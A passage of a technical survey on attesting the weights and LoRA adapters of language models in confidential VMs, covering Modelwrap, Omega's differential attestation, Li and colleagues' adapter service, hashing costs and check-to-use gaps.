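The first step is a public commitment to the weights. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from the model hub Hugging Face, checks the files against the hub's checksums and arranges them in a standard directory structure. It then packs them into a read-only image, computes the hash tree and outputs the root. Because the structure is standard, anybody who repeats the procedure should get the same root.

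Next, Tinfoil binds the commitment to the server by putting the root on the kernel's command line, the list of settings that the kernel receives at boot. The hardware's launch measurement includes this command line, so the measurement indirectly covers the weights, although they are still on the disk at that point.

Finally, the client verifies the attestation report and compares the root in it with the published one. For an open model, the client can also run Modelwrap on the same download to compute the root independently. For a private model, the client can confirm only that the weights are the same as at its last check. The model's owner can also encrypt the image and release the key only to a server that has passed attestation, which keeps the weights secret from Tinfoil.

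Modelwrap verifies the bytes read from disk but not any conversion at load time, so the launch measurement must also cover the inference engine and its settings. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them.

Modelwrap includes the root in the launch measurement, so changing the model requires a reboot. Omega measures models after boot, so it can add one while the platform keeps running. This makes Omega a better fit for a machine that hosts many agents whose components change at different times, while Modelwrap suits a server that runs one model for weeks.

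### What hashing costs

Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, timed the flat SHA-256 check in a small Python library of the same name, which verifies a saved model against a stored digest before loading it. The tests used synthetic files under Linux with Python 3.12, and each result is the median of three runs after a warm-up that put the file in the system's cache. The check took 0.032 seconds for 10 MiB, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB. The time was roughly proportional to file size, at 307 to 312 MiB per second. The paper does not name the processor, and reading from a cold disk could take longer.

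The table below shows times for the compliance analyst, calculated from this rate rather than measured. The last column assumes a machine ten times as fast.

| Component | Size | Time at Modelstamp's rate (arithmetic) | Time at ten times that rate (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16 GB = 15,259 MiB | about 49 s | about 5 s |
| Adapter | 55 MB = 52 MiB | about 0.2 s | about 0.02 s |

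Faster hardware shortens both times but leaves their ratio at roughly 290 to 1. It weakens the case for reusing the base model's digest, since five seconds at every start is easier to accept than 49, though still too slow to repeat for every request. Eventually disk speed becomes the limit, because a processor can't hash data faster than the disk delivers it.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that hashes weights faster by computing Merkle trees on the GPU after the weights have loaded there. On five models of 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 was 1.1 to 30 times as fast with SHA-256 as a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX. With SHA3, the GPU was up to 269 times as fast, mainly because modern CPUs have special instructions that speed up SHA-256. An A100, a data-centre GPU, was 52.4 times as fast as the CPU with SHA-256 on the largest model.

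These ratios reflect a change in both processor and hashing method, since the CPU computed a flat digest in sequence while the GPU computed a tree in parallel. A tree spread over the CPU's 64 cores would probably have narrowed the gap, but Gan and Ghodsi don't report that comparison. Their largest model has a fifth as many parameters as the analyst's, and they didn't test SHA-384, which Omega uses.

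The wide range for SHA-256 is partly due to how the program handles a model's layers, which are scattered across the GPU's memory. Copying them into one continuous block before hashing takes as much extra memory as the model itself, 8.6 gigabytes for the largest one. Hashing them in place takes 54 megabytes of extra memory and was usually fastest. A third variant computes a digest for every layer, so it would show which layers a fine-tuning run had changed. It was usually slowest, especially for a model with 932 small layers.

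Hashing on the GPU also has a security benefit. If the weights are checked on the CPU, someone could alter them afterwards on their way to the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi avoid this by hashing the copy that the GPU will use. But they assume that whoever runs the check is honest. In the compliance case, the cloud operator would run it, so the check would have to run inside a confidential GPU.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, an October 2025 paper from Intel Labs, states that GPU hashing cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but it reports no timings to support this. Its CPU figures are also hard to reconcile. It estimates that a CPU would take 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which implies 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take 36 to 72 seconds, not the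 "several minutes" given elsewhere in the paper.

The claim that measurement takes seconds on a GPU is plausible in itself. The paper says data moves between main memory and the GPU at 32 gigabytes per second, so transferring 100 gigabytes takes at least three seconds. The paper also claims a speed of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which can only apply to data already on the GPU, because the transfer alone takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte. The link to hardware attestation was still planned and depended on a forthcoming Intel technology.

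Tinfoil published timings for both parts of its method. Building the image and its hash tree, which happens once per model version, took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model, just over 4 minutes for one of 183 gigabytes, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for one of 554 gigabytes. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, which fits its design of one 32-byte digest per 4,096-byte block. Loading a model from a fast disk with nothing in the cache took about 80% longer with verification. This delay occurs each time the server loads the model, but answering questions is no slower afterwards. These are the vendor's own benchmarks, and for the loading test it names the type of disk but not the machine.

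### The same model with a new digest

People identify a model by its name and version, but one version can exist as many different sequences of bytes, each with its own digest.

Quantization is the clearest case, since even two quantized copies of equal precision can differ. A converter with a step size of 0.01 stores the earlier weights, 0.013 and 0.017, as the whole numbers 1 and 2, while one with a step size of 0.008 stores both as 2. Both files may be labeled "4-bit", but their digests differ. Requantizing a model with a newer tool or other settings can therefore invalidate its reference value.

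Quantization rounds the weights irreversibly, so a verifier can't compute the provider's published digest from a quantized file. If the conversion is repeatable, the enterprise can create its own reference value by quantizing its vetted 16-bit copy with the same tool, version and settings, then computing the digest of the output.

Resharding the analyst's base model changes its digests but not the values of its 8 billion parameters. If an engineer repacks the model from four files of 4 gigabytes into eight files of 2 gigabytes, each new file has a new digest, and a tree built over the shards gets a new root. Even a flat digest of all the files in order would probably change, because model files usually begin with a header that lists their contents. The attestation service then can't reuse M1 and has to hash the full 16 gigabytes again.

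One remedy is to standardize the packaging, as Modelwrap does with its exact download and standard directory structure. Another is to hash the weights themselves. Gan and Ghodsi compute their digest from the arrays of weights in GPU memory, layer by layer, so the number of files the arrays came from shouldn't affect it. Splitting individual arrays among several GPUs still would. Requantizing would also change the digest, as it should, since the model then computes with different numbers.

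The digest can also stay the same while the software around the model changes. In one of her tests, Dhekne saved a model with version 1.5.1 of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and checked it under version 1.5.2. The file's digest still matched, and only the separately recorded library versions showed the difference. The inference engine that runs a language model can change in the same way, so the analyst's manifest lists dependencies separately from weights.

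## Measuring the adapter and showing that it is in use

Hashing the compliance analyst's adapter takes a fraction of a second, but showing that the adapter is in use is harder. If the digest L1 matches its reference value, the attestation service has hashed the approved 55 megabytes, but the inference engine may have loaded a different file. Even with the right file, a scale of zero or a wrong layer assignment could keep the adapter from working as the enterprise trained it to. A verifier therefore has to establish that the bytes are the approved ones, that the engine loaded them, and that the adapter affected the output.

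Li and colleagues tested all three on a service that runs in an Intel TDX confidential VM.

### A service with two secrets

The client has confidential input, and the adapter's owner has weights that it wants others to use without seeing. The cloud operator supplies the machine, network and storage. The operator should not learn either secret, and the client and the owner should not learn each other's. The base model, Qwen3-0.6B, is public, but the client and the owner still have to approve its identity.

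The owner's adapter turns conversations about hotels and restaurants into structured records, for instance of the area, price range and booking day that a customer wants. It has rank 16 and α = 32, so the product BA enters the sum with a scale of 32/16 = 2. It modifies seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, and each modification needs an A and a B:

28 × 7 × 2 = 392 low-rank matrices.

The encrypted adapter takes up 51.4 MiB, about 13% of the size of the base model's files (392.7 MiB). The compliance analyst's adapter is only a third of one per cent of the size of its base model. The proportion is higher here because Qwen3-0.6B is small, its weights have only 4 bits each, and the adapter modifies more kinds of matrix. Reusing the base model's digest would save about 88% of the hashing here, compared with 99.7% for the analyst's two weight files.

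The client and the owner each connect to the service over TLS, the protocol that also encrypts web traffic, and each carries out the same check:

1. The party sends a fresh 32-byte nonce.
2. The service computes a digest d of the connection's details, and the hardware includes d in the signed attestation report.
3. The party checks the signature, the platform's status and the measurements of the booted software. It then recomputes d from its own nonce and role and from the TLS key that the connection actually uses.
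4. If everything matches, the party signs d with its own credential, so the service knows whether it is dealing with the client or the owner.
5. The owner sends the adapter's decryption key, or the client sends its input.

The digest has this form:

d = SHA-512(protocol, nonce, TLS public key, session, role, workload name, H(boot log))

The TLS key ties the report to the endpoint that will receive the secret, so an impostor who relays a genuine report from another machine fails the check. The role prevents a client's connection from being mistaken for the owner's. The party uses the workload name only to look up the policy, since an altered program could report any name. Either party can release or withhold its secret without the other's approval.

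The service can't hash the decrypted adapter until it has the key, so the owner has to release the key based only on the software's measurements. The service then decrypts the adapter and checks its identity inside the confidential VM. The manifest should list the digest of the decrypted weights, because encrypting the same adapter again produces a different file.

### Two tampered boots

Li and colleagues started the service five times on real TDX hardware. Three boots were normal, and both parties accepted them. For the fourth, the researchers altered the program but let it report its old name, and for the fifth they changed the boot parameters. The check rejected both before the owner sent a key or the client sent any input. The researchers also took two existing reports and altered the details behind d in 18 ways, for example with a different role or TLS key. The verifier rejected all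 18 altered versions and accepted the two originals.

Two tampered boots are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the check compares digests and has no threshold to tune. The test mainly confirms that the implementation compares the digests before either owner releases its secret.

The normal boots passed only under a relaxed policy. The cloud platform reported its status as "OutOfDate", which means it lagged behind the security level Intel expects. Li and colleagues applied the strict policy to six reports, and it rejected all of them. They then wrote a policy that explicitly accepts this status and keeps the other checks. They also left Secure Boot off and relied on measurements of the boot software.

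### The gap between the check and the use

A correct digest check doesn't help if someone replaces the adapter file in the check-to-use gap, after the attestation service has hashed it and before the engine opens it. To close this gap, a loader has to satisfy two conditions:

H(b_checked) = reference value, and b_used = b_checked.

Here b_checked is the bytes the loader hashed, and b_used is the bytes the engine computes with. A digest check covers only the first condition.

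Li and colleagues compared two loaders that make the same digest check. One hashes the file and then gives the engine its path, so the engine opens the file again. The other reads the file into memory once, hashes those bytes and builds the engine's weight arrays from them. The researchers replaced the base model's weight file after the check, on storage they had left writable for the purpose. This changed all 180 outputs with the loader that reopened the file and none with the loader that used the checked bytes. Without a replacement, the two loaders produced identical outputs in all 180 pairs, so the safer method didn't alter normal behaviour. Both loaders also refused a file replaced before the check, in all 24 runs.

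The experiment replaced base weights. This service's adapter was not exposed to the same attack, because the service decrypts it and builds the 392 matrices in memory, without writing a plaintext file that someone could replace. But many inference engines load adapters from a file path, and the result applies directly to them.

Making the file unchangeable also works. When Li and colleagues put the files in a read-only image that the boot measurements covered, both loaders gave the same outputs in all 144 pairs, and all 24 attempts to write to the files failed. A verifier therefore needs evidence either that the file cannot change or that the engine uses the checked copy. Loading the checked copy took a median of 6.2 seconds, compared with 5.6 for reopening the path, but times varied so much between boots that the difference may be chance.

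*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) closes the gap for confidential inputs in a similar way. Its system hashes the copy already in protected memory. If the data are too large to keep there, the system verifies each part against the recorded digest when a program reads it, as dm-verity does for disk blocks.

Differential attestation reuses digests, so loading the wrong model or adapter would affect every report until the next measurement. In Omega, the model and its adapters stay in the memory of a separate language-model service that the agents cannot reach. The stored digests remain accurate if this service received the copy that the attestation service hashed and nothing overwrites it afterwards. Li and colleagues' service prevents overwriting by refusing a second adapter key once the model is ready.

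### Whether the adapter changes the output

Before the engine uses the adapter, Li and colleagues' service checks which matrices it contains, their shapes and number types, and the adapter's rank and scale. The researchers altered these properties in 36 ways, and the service rejected every altered version. They ran these tests on the checking component inside a process that had already loaded, so the tests don't count as 36 full starts of the service.

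For the compliance analyst, the same check would require 4 × 32 × 2 = 256 matrices. It would detect an adapter with a missing layer or the wrong rank, but not one whose matrices are attached to the wrong layer. The loader therefore has to be part of the measured code.

To test whether the loaded adapter had any effect, Li and colleagues sent the same 48 requests to the model in several modes. They ran the whole test in three processes, which gave 144 pairs of outputs for each comparison.

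| Comparison | Pairs that differed |
|---|---|
| Adapter enabled, adapter disabled | 144 of 144 |
| Adapter enabled, adapter loaded with scale 0 | 144 of 144 |
| Adapter disabled, adapter loaded with scale 0 | 0 of 144 |
| Protected service, direct call in the same confidential VM | 0 of 144 |

The third comparison is the control. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so the same model gives the same answer every time, and the differences in the first two rows must come from the adapter. For the same reason, the three repetitions added little, and the evidence amounts to about 48 separate cases. The analyst runs at a temperature of 0.2, where two runs can differ by chance. A similar test of the analyst would require switching off random sampling or comparing the model's scores directly.

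The digest has to establish that the right adapter is in use, because a wrong adapter would also change the output. The study's task results give some idea of how much the adapter contributed. The protected service extracted the complete record correctly in 60% of 400 dialogues. The base model without the adapter, but with three worked examples in its prompt, did so in 14.25%. This comparison doesn't isolate the adapter's effect, because the base model ran on a GPU at higher precision.

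A client with a copy of the adapter could check the service by comparing answers within one confidential VM, where the protected service and a direct call produced the same tokens for all 400 dialogues. The check would not work between platforms, because a different answer could mean either that the operator had swapped the adapter or that the hardware was different. When Li and colleagues ran the adapter on a GPU with a 16-bit base model and the same input and output limits, only 310 of the 400 texts matched those from the CPU with its 4-bit base.

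Li and colleagues ran the comparisons with the adapter switched on and off on a research version that has its own measurements. They left the switch out of the production interface because anyone able to use it could disable the approved adapter. A remote client therefore never sees these comparisons and has only indirect evidence that the adapter is in use. The tests show that the inference code shared by both versions applies the adapter, the measurements show that the approved production image is running, and that image has no way to set the adapter's scale to zero.

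### How an adapter can load without taking effect

Ordinary mistakes can have the same result as a disabled adapter. In Hugging Face's PEFT library, as in the original LoRA method, a new adapter by default has no effect until someone trains it. Hugging Face's troubleshooting advice describes a common error in which a developer loads a trained model with the function that sets up a new adapter. The model may then answer like its base even though the approved file on disk has the correct digest. If the names of the adapter's matrices don't match those the loader expects, the library may only print a warning and continue.

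Server settings can distort an adapter too. The *LoRA Adapters* guide for vLLM, a widely used inference engine, says an operator can restrict adapters to certain kinds of matrix. If the operator allowed only the attention output matrices, the analyst's adapter would affect only one of the four matrices it targets in each layer. The guide also describes a mode for models made of many specialised sub-networks ("experts") in which the operator declares how each adapter file arranges its weights. vLLM doesn't verify this declaration, so if it is wrong, the weights load into the wrong places without an error and the model produces garbage.

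The adapter's digest is correct in all these cases. The manifest therefore has to record the layout and the loader's other settings as well as the adapter's scale and targets, and the report has to contain a digest of the configuration in use. An enterprise can add a functional test with a few fixed prompts and known answers, which would catch garbage output or base-model behaviour but not a subtle change.

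### Cost and scale of the study

Li and colleagues timed 1,152 requests over 12 boots and found that the protected service took 0.94% longer than direct calls to the model, with a 95% interval of 0.64% to 1.26%. The average request took about 1.4 seconds. For the shortest requests the extra time was 2.2%, because the fixed communication time is a larger share of the total. Setting up a connection, including attestation, took a median of 0.14 seconds.

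Both sides of this comparison ran inside the confidential VM, so the 0.94% is the overhead of the service around the model, mainly communication and scheduling. It excludes any overhead from TDX itself and from loading, when the service checks the weights.

The study covers one fixed adapter on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, running on eight virtual CPU cores. The compliance analyst's model is about 13 times as large and runs on a confidential GPU. The checked bytes must therefore move from CPU memory to GPU memory, and the engine may rearrange or convert them on the way, so the condition b_used = b_checked has to hold over a longer path. Li and colleagues leave serving several adapters, releasing new versions and changing keys to future work, although commercial inference engines already do the first two.

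### Adapters that load while the server runs

In vLLM, an administrator can add an adapter to a running server by sending it a name and a file path. A plug-in can also add adapters automatically. When a request names an adapter that the server doesn't have, the plug-in looks for it in a local directory or on Hugging Face and loads the first match. The `load_inplace` option replaces an adapter's weights while keeping its name, which is useful in training systems that update an adapter continuously. Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters* describes a similar function that overwrites one adapter's weights in memory with another's.

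A stored digest can become out of date if an adapter is replaced under the same name. Suppose the attestation service hashes the file for "analyst-lora" on Monday and stores the digest L1. On Tuesday an administrator replaces the weights in place. On Wednesday the service finds "analyst-lora" in its store and reports L1. The report is wrong even though nobody has tampered with the store, because L1 describes weights that are no longer in memory.

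vLLM's *Security* calls dynamic loading "not a secure operation". The feature is off by default, and vLLM recommends limiting it to trusted administrators. In the compliance case this advice isn't enough, because the likeliest administrator is the cloud operator, whom the enterprise doesn't trust. Blocking the two adapter commands isn't enough either. vLLM has another command, `/update_weights`, that can change the model, and the server doesn't ask for a key when it receives this command, even if the operator has configured one for the ordinary interface.

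It would be safer to route every adapter change through the attestation service. The service would copy the new adapter into protected memory, hash it and compare the digest with the manifest. It would then pass the same bytes to the engine and replace the stored digest in one step. vLLM's command takes a path, so checking the file separately beforehand would leave the gap between check and load that Li and colleagues exploited. The service should also let running requests finish before it switches, since an answer could otherwise begin with one version of the adapter and end with another.

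The manifest for such a server needs a list of permitted digests for each adapter name, because the name alone doesn't identify the weights. It also has to record whether dynamic loading, automatic lookup and other commands that change weights are enabled. The report for an answer must give the digest of the adapter in use when the answer was generated.

AMD's *LoRA Adapters*, the documentation for a commercial serving product, shows how a server can make this choice visible. In the default "static" mode, the list of adapters is fixed when someone creates the service. In "dynamic" mode, an administrator can add and remove adapters at any time. The mode cannot change after startup, so a verifier could determine it from a measurement of the startup configuration. The serving program has read-only access to the adapter directory in both modes, but in dynamic mode files can still be added to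 or removed from the underlying disk. Read-only access prevents the serving program from changing a file, but not whoever controls the disk, so it lacks the protection of the measured read-only image in Li and colleagues' test.

### Several adapters on one base model

A server can keep many adapters in memory and choose one for each request. Bodea and colleagues designed Omega this way. Each base model has one language-model service where agents' adapters are registered, and the service may process requests from several agents in one batch. In their sample program, a coordinator and an analyst share a base model but use different adapters.

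In this arrangement, a list of everything in memory gives little evidence of which adapter produced a particular answer. If a routing error sent the analyst's request through the coordinator's adapter, both digests would still be correct and both adapters approved. The manifest therefore has to assign an adapter to each agent, and the report has to name the adapter that handled the request. Li and colleagues suggest adding the adapter's identity to the request's authorisation, along with the client's permissions and the owner's conditions of use. They also propose testing the routing by alternating between adapters from different owners.

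Duddu and He already sign evidence for individual answers. Each signature covers a hash of the system prompt, the recorded input, the model's measurement and the output. This format would suit a server with several adapters if the model's measurement consisted of separate digests for the base and the selected adapter. A verifier would still have to trust the measured code to record the adapter that the engine actually selected.

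Some engines can also apply several adapters to the same request. vLLM allows only one per prompt, and if a prompt with both audio and an image would trigger a default adapter for each, vLLM applies neither. OpenVINO's *LoRA Adapters*, which documents the engine that Li and colleagues used, describes blending adapters with different weights and changing the blend between one call and the next. The effective matrix is then

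W = W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the adapters' final scales. Suppose a base weight is 0.50, and at full strength one adapter adds 0.10 while the other subtracts 0.04. With both scales at 1 the result is 0.56. With scales of 0.7 and 0.5 it is 0.50 + 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.55. The three digests are the same in both cases, but the model is different.

OpenVINO's *Efficient Image Generation Serving* describes an image server that lets the user override the adapters' scales in each request. For a server like this, the manifest must list the permitted combinations of adapters, with a value or range for each scale, and the report must give the values used. Approving each adapter separately is not enough, because two adapters may be harmful only in combination. The manifest should state the final multiplier, because "alpha" means different things in different software. The original LoRA formula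 divides α by the rank, while in OpenVINO's server "alpha" is the adapter's overall strength and defaults to 1.

### Adapters merged into the base model

An operator can also merge the adapter into the base weights in advance, which Hugging Face recommends to avoid the delay of a separate adapter. OpenVINO's image server has a comparable mode called FUSE. A fused adapter is always active, the server cannot undo the fusion, and the adapter no longer appears among the models a user can select. The server can still apply other adapters on top of it, so a request for the "base model" may go to a base with a fused adapter.

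Merging prevents the engine from silently ignoring the adapter, but it also removes most of the benefit of differential attestation. The merged analyst is a single 16-gigabyte model with one digest, F1. When the enterprise retrains the adapter, the attestation service has to hash all 16 gigabytes again, and no one can tell from the new digest, F2, whether the adapter, the scale or the base model changed. Duddu and He's system has the same drawback even if it doesn't merge them, because it takes a single hash over the base model and its adapter together.

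A verifier with approved copies of the base model and the adapter could repeat the merge and compare digests, but this works only if every rounding step is identical. According to Hugging Face's documentation, users of quantized models should expect small deviations after merging, and any deviation would make the comparison fail.

Rounding can also erase part of the adapter. With the earlier quantization step of 0.01, if the adapter raises a weight from 0.013 to 0.014, both values round to 0.01 and the change disappears. If it raises a weight from 0.0145 to 0.0155, the rounded value goes from 0.01 to 0.02, so the change grows tenfold. A merged model in a low-precision format therefore needs its own functional test, even if the adapter passed one before merging.

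What the manifest can record depends on where the merge takes place. If the engine receives the base model and the adapter separately and merges them inside the confidential VM, the attestation service can hash both before the merge. The report can then list M1 and L2 separately, provided it also includes the merging code and its settings. After the next retraining, only the adapter needs a new measurement, though the engine has to start again from an unmerged copy of the base.

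If the model arrives already merged, the manifest must list F2 as a separate component. It should also record M1, L2, the final scale, the numerical format and the exact version of the merging tool, to preserve the connection between F2 and its parts. Those entries describe the model's history, and a digest of the merged file can't confirm them. The enterprise could run the merge inside another attested VM, which would sign a statement linking the digests of the inputs to F2.

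A Merkle tree with a separate digest for each matrix would recover some of the lost detail. Retraining the analyst's adapter can change at most 128 attention matrices, four in each of 32 layers. If feed-forward matrices also had new digests, something other than the adapter must have changed. If only attention matrices had new digests, the cause could be either a retrained adapter or an edit to the same matrices in the base model.

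## Running the differential protocol

Omega's protocol has three phases. Initialisation runs each time the machine boots, platform attestation runs once for each user, and agent execution runs with every request. Bodea and colleagues designed it so that the slow measurements are rare and a typical request needs only a short measurement.

### Initialisation

When the compliance analyst's confidential VM starts, the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the chip, measures the trusted monitor. The firmware and a Linux-based kernel component load next, and the virtual TPM records both. The kernel component manages the agents' memory, storage and devices. Changing the monitor's built-in reference values for the firmware or the kernel component would also change the hardware's measurement of the monitor, so the change would be noticed.

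The kernel component then attests the GPU, checking its identity, firmware version and ability to work as a TEE. It opens an encrypted channel to the GPU with SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. From then on, the GPU rejects requests from outside the channel, including any from the cloud's host system. Omega keeps the GPU's report so users can check it later.

### Platform attestation

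Before sending any employee data, the enterprise checks the platform in five steps:

1. The enterprise sends a nonce.
2. Omega's attestation service generates a key pair for a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over a public connection.
3. The service requests a hardware report from the AMD Secure Processor. For the report's outside-data field it supplies the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of its new public key.
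4. The service returns the hardware report, the GPU's report, the public key and the virtual TPM's measurements.
5. The enterprise verifies all of these, generates its own key pair and completes the exchange. The resulting shared key encrypts its later requests.

In basic Diffie–Hellman, one party has a private number a and the other has a private number b. They send each other gᵃ and gᵇ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Both can then compute gᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ has no practical way to do so. The method doesn't show who is at the other end, so the cloud operator could intercept the connection, substitute its own public key and read everything. The hash in step 3 prevents this, because a substituted key would not match the hash that the hardware signed.

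The GPU's report dates from initialisation, before the enterprise sent its nonce. So although the enterprise learns that the hardware report is new, it relies on the measured platform to have kept the same GPU connected since boot.

The written protocol doesn't explain how a user ties the virtual TPM's measurements to the hardware's signature, and none of the three values in the outside-data field comes from the virtual TPM. This matters little for the firmware and the kernel component, since a genuine monitor would not have booted the wrong ones. But the orchestrator also loads during boot, and Bodea and colleagues don't mention a built-in reference value for it. Including a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in the signed field would close this gap.

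### Agent execution

Each request to the analyst contains the user's policy and a new nonce. The first time anyone uses the application, Omega fetches the agent's code, the base model, the adapter and the agent provider's policy from an external registry. The attestation service measures each of them and stores the digests in protected memory. Omega then runs the agent. Once the answer is ready, the service hashes the input, the user's policy and the answer. It combines these hashes with the stored digests and the nonce to form the differential attestation report, which the user receives with the answer.

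The two policies have separate digests because they change at different times. The agent provider's policy comes with the agent, so its digest can be reused for many requests, while the user's policy may be new each time.

The enterprise sees the adapter's digest only after the agent has processed its data. If the adapter is wrong, the enterprise can discard the answer but can't take back the data. It can avoid this by first sending a harmless test request and checking the report.

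The processor's hardware signs the platform report but not each differential report. The platform report covers the public key of the attestation service, which issues the differential reports. The written protocol doesn't specify which key authenticates a differential report. If it is only the shared key from the exchange, the enterprise knows that the report came from the attested service, because nobody else has that key. An auditor could not rely on the same report, because the enterprise could have used the key to write it. A separate signing key, also covered by the platform report, would make the evidence useful to third parties.

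### What the protocol leaves open

Bodea and colleagues do not specify when Omega discards a stored measurement. Omega fetches components on the application's first use. If the enterprise later registers version 2 of the adapter, the protocol does not make a running application fetch it. The reports would correctly continue to list L1, but the enterprise would be getting answers from an adapter it meant to replace.

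A restart creates a more serious problem. Omega starts a language-model service when an agent needs a model that isn't running. If that service crashes and restarts, it has to reload the weights. If it then reuses M1, it attests to bytes it has not hashed. A safe rule would be to tie each digest to one loaded copy of a component and delete the digest whenever that copy is unloaded, replaced or overwritten.

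It is also unclear whether the adapter has its own digest. Omega's interface has separate commands for registering an agent image and an adapter, which suggests separate measurements. But the description of how an agent starts includes the optional adapter weights in the application image. If the service hashes that image as a whole, retraining the adapter changes the image's digest, and the user can't tell from the digest whether the weights or the code changed.

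The report doesn't have to include a timestamp for each measurement, so a digest in it could be five minutes or five weeks old.

### The cost of a hundred requests

Bodea and colleagues timed each kind of measurement over 100 runs, using SHA-384 and an attestation service reached over HTTPS. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. The input and output together took about 0.2 seconds. Hashing a few kilobytes of text takes far less than a millisecond, so most of the 0.2 seconds is probably the fixed overhead of calling the service.

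Let P, M, A and I stand for these four times. A service that measures everything for each of n requests needs

n(P + M + A + I),

while a service that reuses the first three measurements needs

P + M + A + nI.

The table applies these formulas to 100 requests from one user. The last three rows include one adapter change during those requests.

| Case | Calculation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Measure everything for every request | 100 × 25.7 s | 2,570 s |
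| Attest the platform once, measure the rest every time | 8.3 s + 100 × 17.4 s | about 1,748 s |
| Differential attestation | 25.5 s + 100 × 0.2 s | 45.5 s |
| Differential, adapter changes and has its own digest | 45.5 s + about 0.1 s | about 45.6 s |
| Differential, adapter changes inside the agent image | 45.5 s + 1.6 s | 47.1 s |
| Differential, change discards all of the application's digests | 45.5 s + 17.2 s | 62.7 s |

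Differential attestation is about 56 times faster here, taking about 45 seconds instead of roughly 43 minutes. It saves no time on a single request, but as the number of requests grows, the speedup approaches 25.7/0.2, or about 128 times. Handling inputs and outputs faster would raise that limit. The model accounts for about 61% of the time saved, the platform for 33% and the agent's code for 6%.

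The baseline in the first row is unusually wasteful because it hashes the whole model again for every question. Few operators would do this, and they would more likely omit the model from the evidence altogether. In practice, reuse therefore lets operators include the model's digest in every report with almost no extra computation.

Bodea and colleagues did not time an adapter on its own, so the figure of 0.1 seconds is an estimate. They also don't state the size of the model behind the 15.6 seconds. If it had 16 gigabytes, the analyst's 55-megabyte adapter would take

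15.6 × 0.055/16 ≈ 0.05 seconds.

If the model was 8 gigabytes, like the 8-bit one in their agent tests, the same calculation gives about 0.11 seconds. Neither estimate includes the time for fetching the adapter or loading it onto the GPU.

Update time depends more on what Omega discards than on how fast it hashes. If Omega deletes only L1 when version 2 arrives, the update takes a fraction of a second. If it treats the update as a new application and discards everything, the update takes 17.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent re-hashing the unchanged base model. That delay would be barely noticeable to an enterprise that retrains its adapter once a month, but significant to one that updates it every few minutes.

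These figures are for one user. The application's stored digests can serve everybody, but each new user has to attest the platform with a new nonce. For 100 users with one request each, the total could reach

100 × 8.3 + 17.2 + 100 × 0.2 = 867.2 seconds.

The real total would probably be lower, because Omega attests the GPU at initialisation and can give every user the same GPU report.

### What the formal proof covers

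Many users can run this protocol at once while an attacker interferes with their messages, so tests can't cover every possible sequence of events. Bodea and colleagues therefore modelled the protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that checks whether any sequence of events permitted by a protocol's rules violates a stated property. The attacker in the model controls the network and can read, change and drop any message. The model has no limit on the number of users, Omega instances or protocol runs.

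They proved one property for each of two phases. For platform attestation, they proved that if a user accepts a shared key as belonging to an Omega instance with a given configuration, then an instance with that configuration established the key and the attacker never learns it.

The agent execution property applies if a user checks the report and then accepts result d for request r. In that case, a genuine Omega instance computed d for r before the user accepted it, using exactly the combination of code, model, adapter and agent policy that r requires, and the attacker learns neither r nor d. An operator who controls only the network therefore can't pass off an old answer, or an answer from another model, as the response to this request.

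Tamarin confirmed both properties in about 200 seconds. For this result, Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware attestation of the VM and the GPU works correctly, and that Omega reaches its registry over a secure, attested channel. They do not consider availability, since an attacker who can drop every message can always stop the service.

The proof also models the two phases separately. In practice, the second phase uses a key from the first. Two protocols that are each secure alone can fail when combined, for example if an attacker can reuse a message from one in the other. Nothing suggests that Omega has this flaw, but the proof does not rule it out.

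The proof covers the protocol's messages but not the software that implements them. A bug in the orchestrator's Python code could make it report the wrong adapter without contradicting the proof's model. The main events Bodea and colleagues define for the proof include a request, an execution and a user's acceptance, but not a change to a component after it is measured. The proof therefore supports the way Omega assembles and delivers a report more than the reuse of old digests.

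### What the prototype tested

In Omega's design, the processor's privilege levels protect the stored digests. The trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the kernel component and the orchestrator run one level below it, and the agents and the language-model service run at the lowest. A compromised agent can't write to the memory of the levels above.

The prototype lacks this separation, and Bodea and colleagues evaluated it without trusted boot. Their machine had a confidential VM and a confidential GPU, so the results reflect the overhead of both. But they did not test whether a hostile agent can reach the stored digests or whether the boot measurements detect an altered orchestrator.

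Bodea and colleagues estimated the missing overhead from a separate measurement. Switching between privilege levels and back takes 24,465 processor cycles, or about 0.01 milliseconds. An agent makes three calls to Omega when it starts and two in each turn, and every call needs two switches. A task with ten turns therefore needs 23 calls and 46 switches, which take about half a millisecond. They put the overhead at 0.005% to 0.03% of total task time. The estimate suggests that the isolation would add little time, but it does not show whether the isolation would hold.

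Omega's headline speeds also leave out attestation. In a benchmark of website tasks, Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than a setup with a separate confidential VM for each agent. To make the comparison fair, Bodea and colleagues left the time for calculating measurements out of Omega's results. A user who wants a report on every answer would wait about 17 seconds longer on the application's first request and 0.2 seconds longer on later ones. In another of their tests, one language model call took about 1.67 seconds, so 0.2 seconds would add 12% to a task with one call but about 1% to a task with ten.

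### The condition for reusing a measurement

Suppose that the attestation service hashes the adapter at time t₀ and that a request uses it from t₁ to t₂. Let b(t) be the adapter's bytes in memory at time t. The stored digest describes this request correctly if

b(t) = b(t₀) for every t from t₁ to t₂.

This is the check-to-use gap again, except that it now lasts as long as the service keeps the digest. Li and colleagues had to protect their weights for the seconds between hashing and loading, while Omega may have to protect its weights for weeks.

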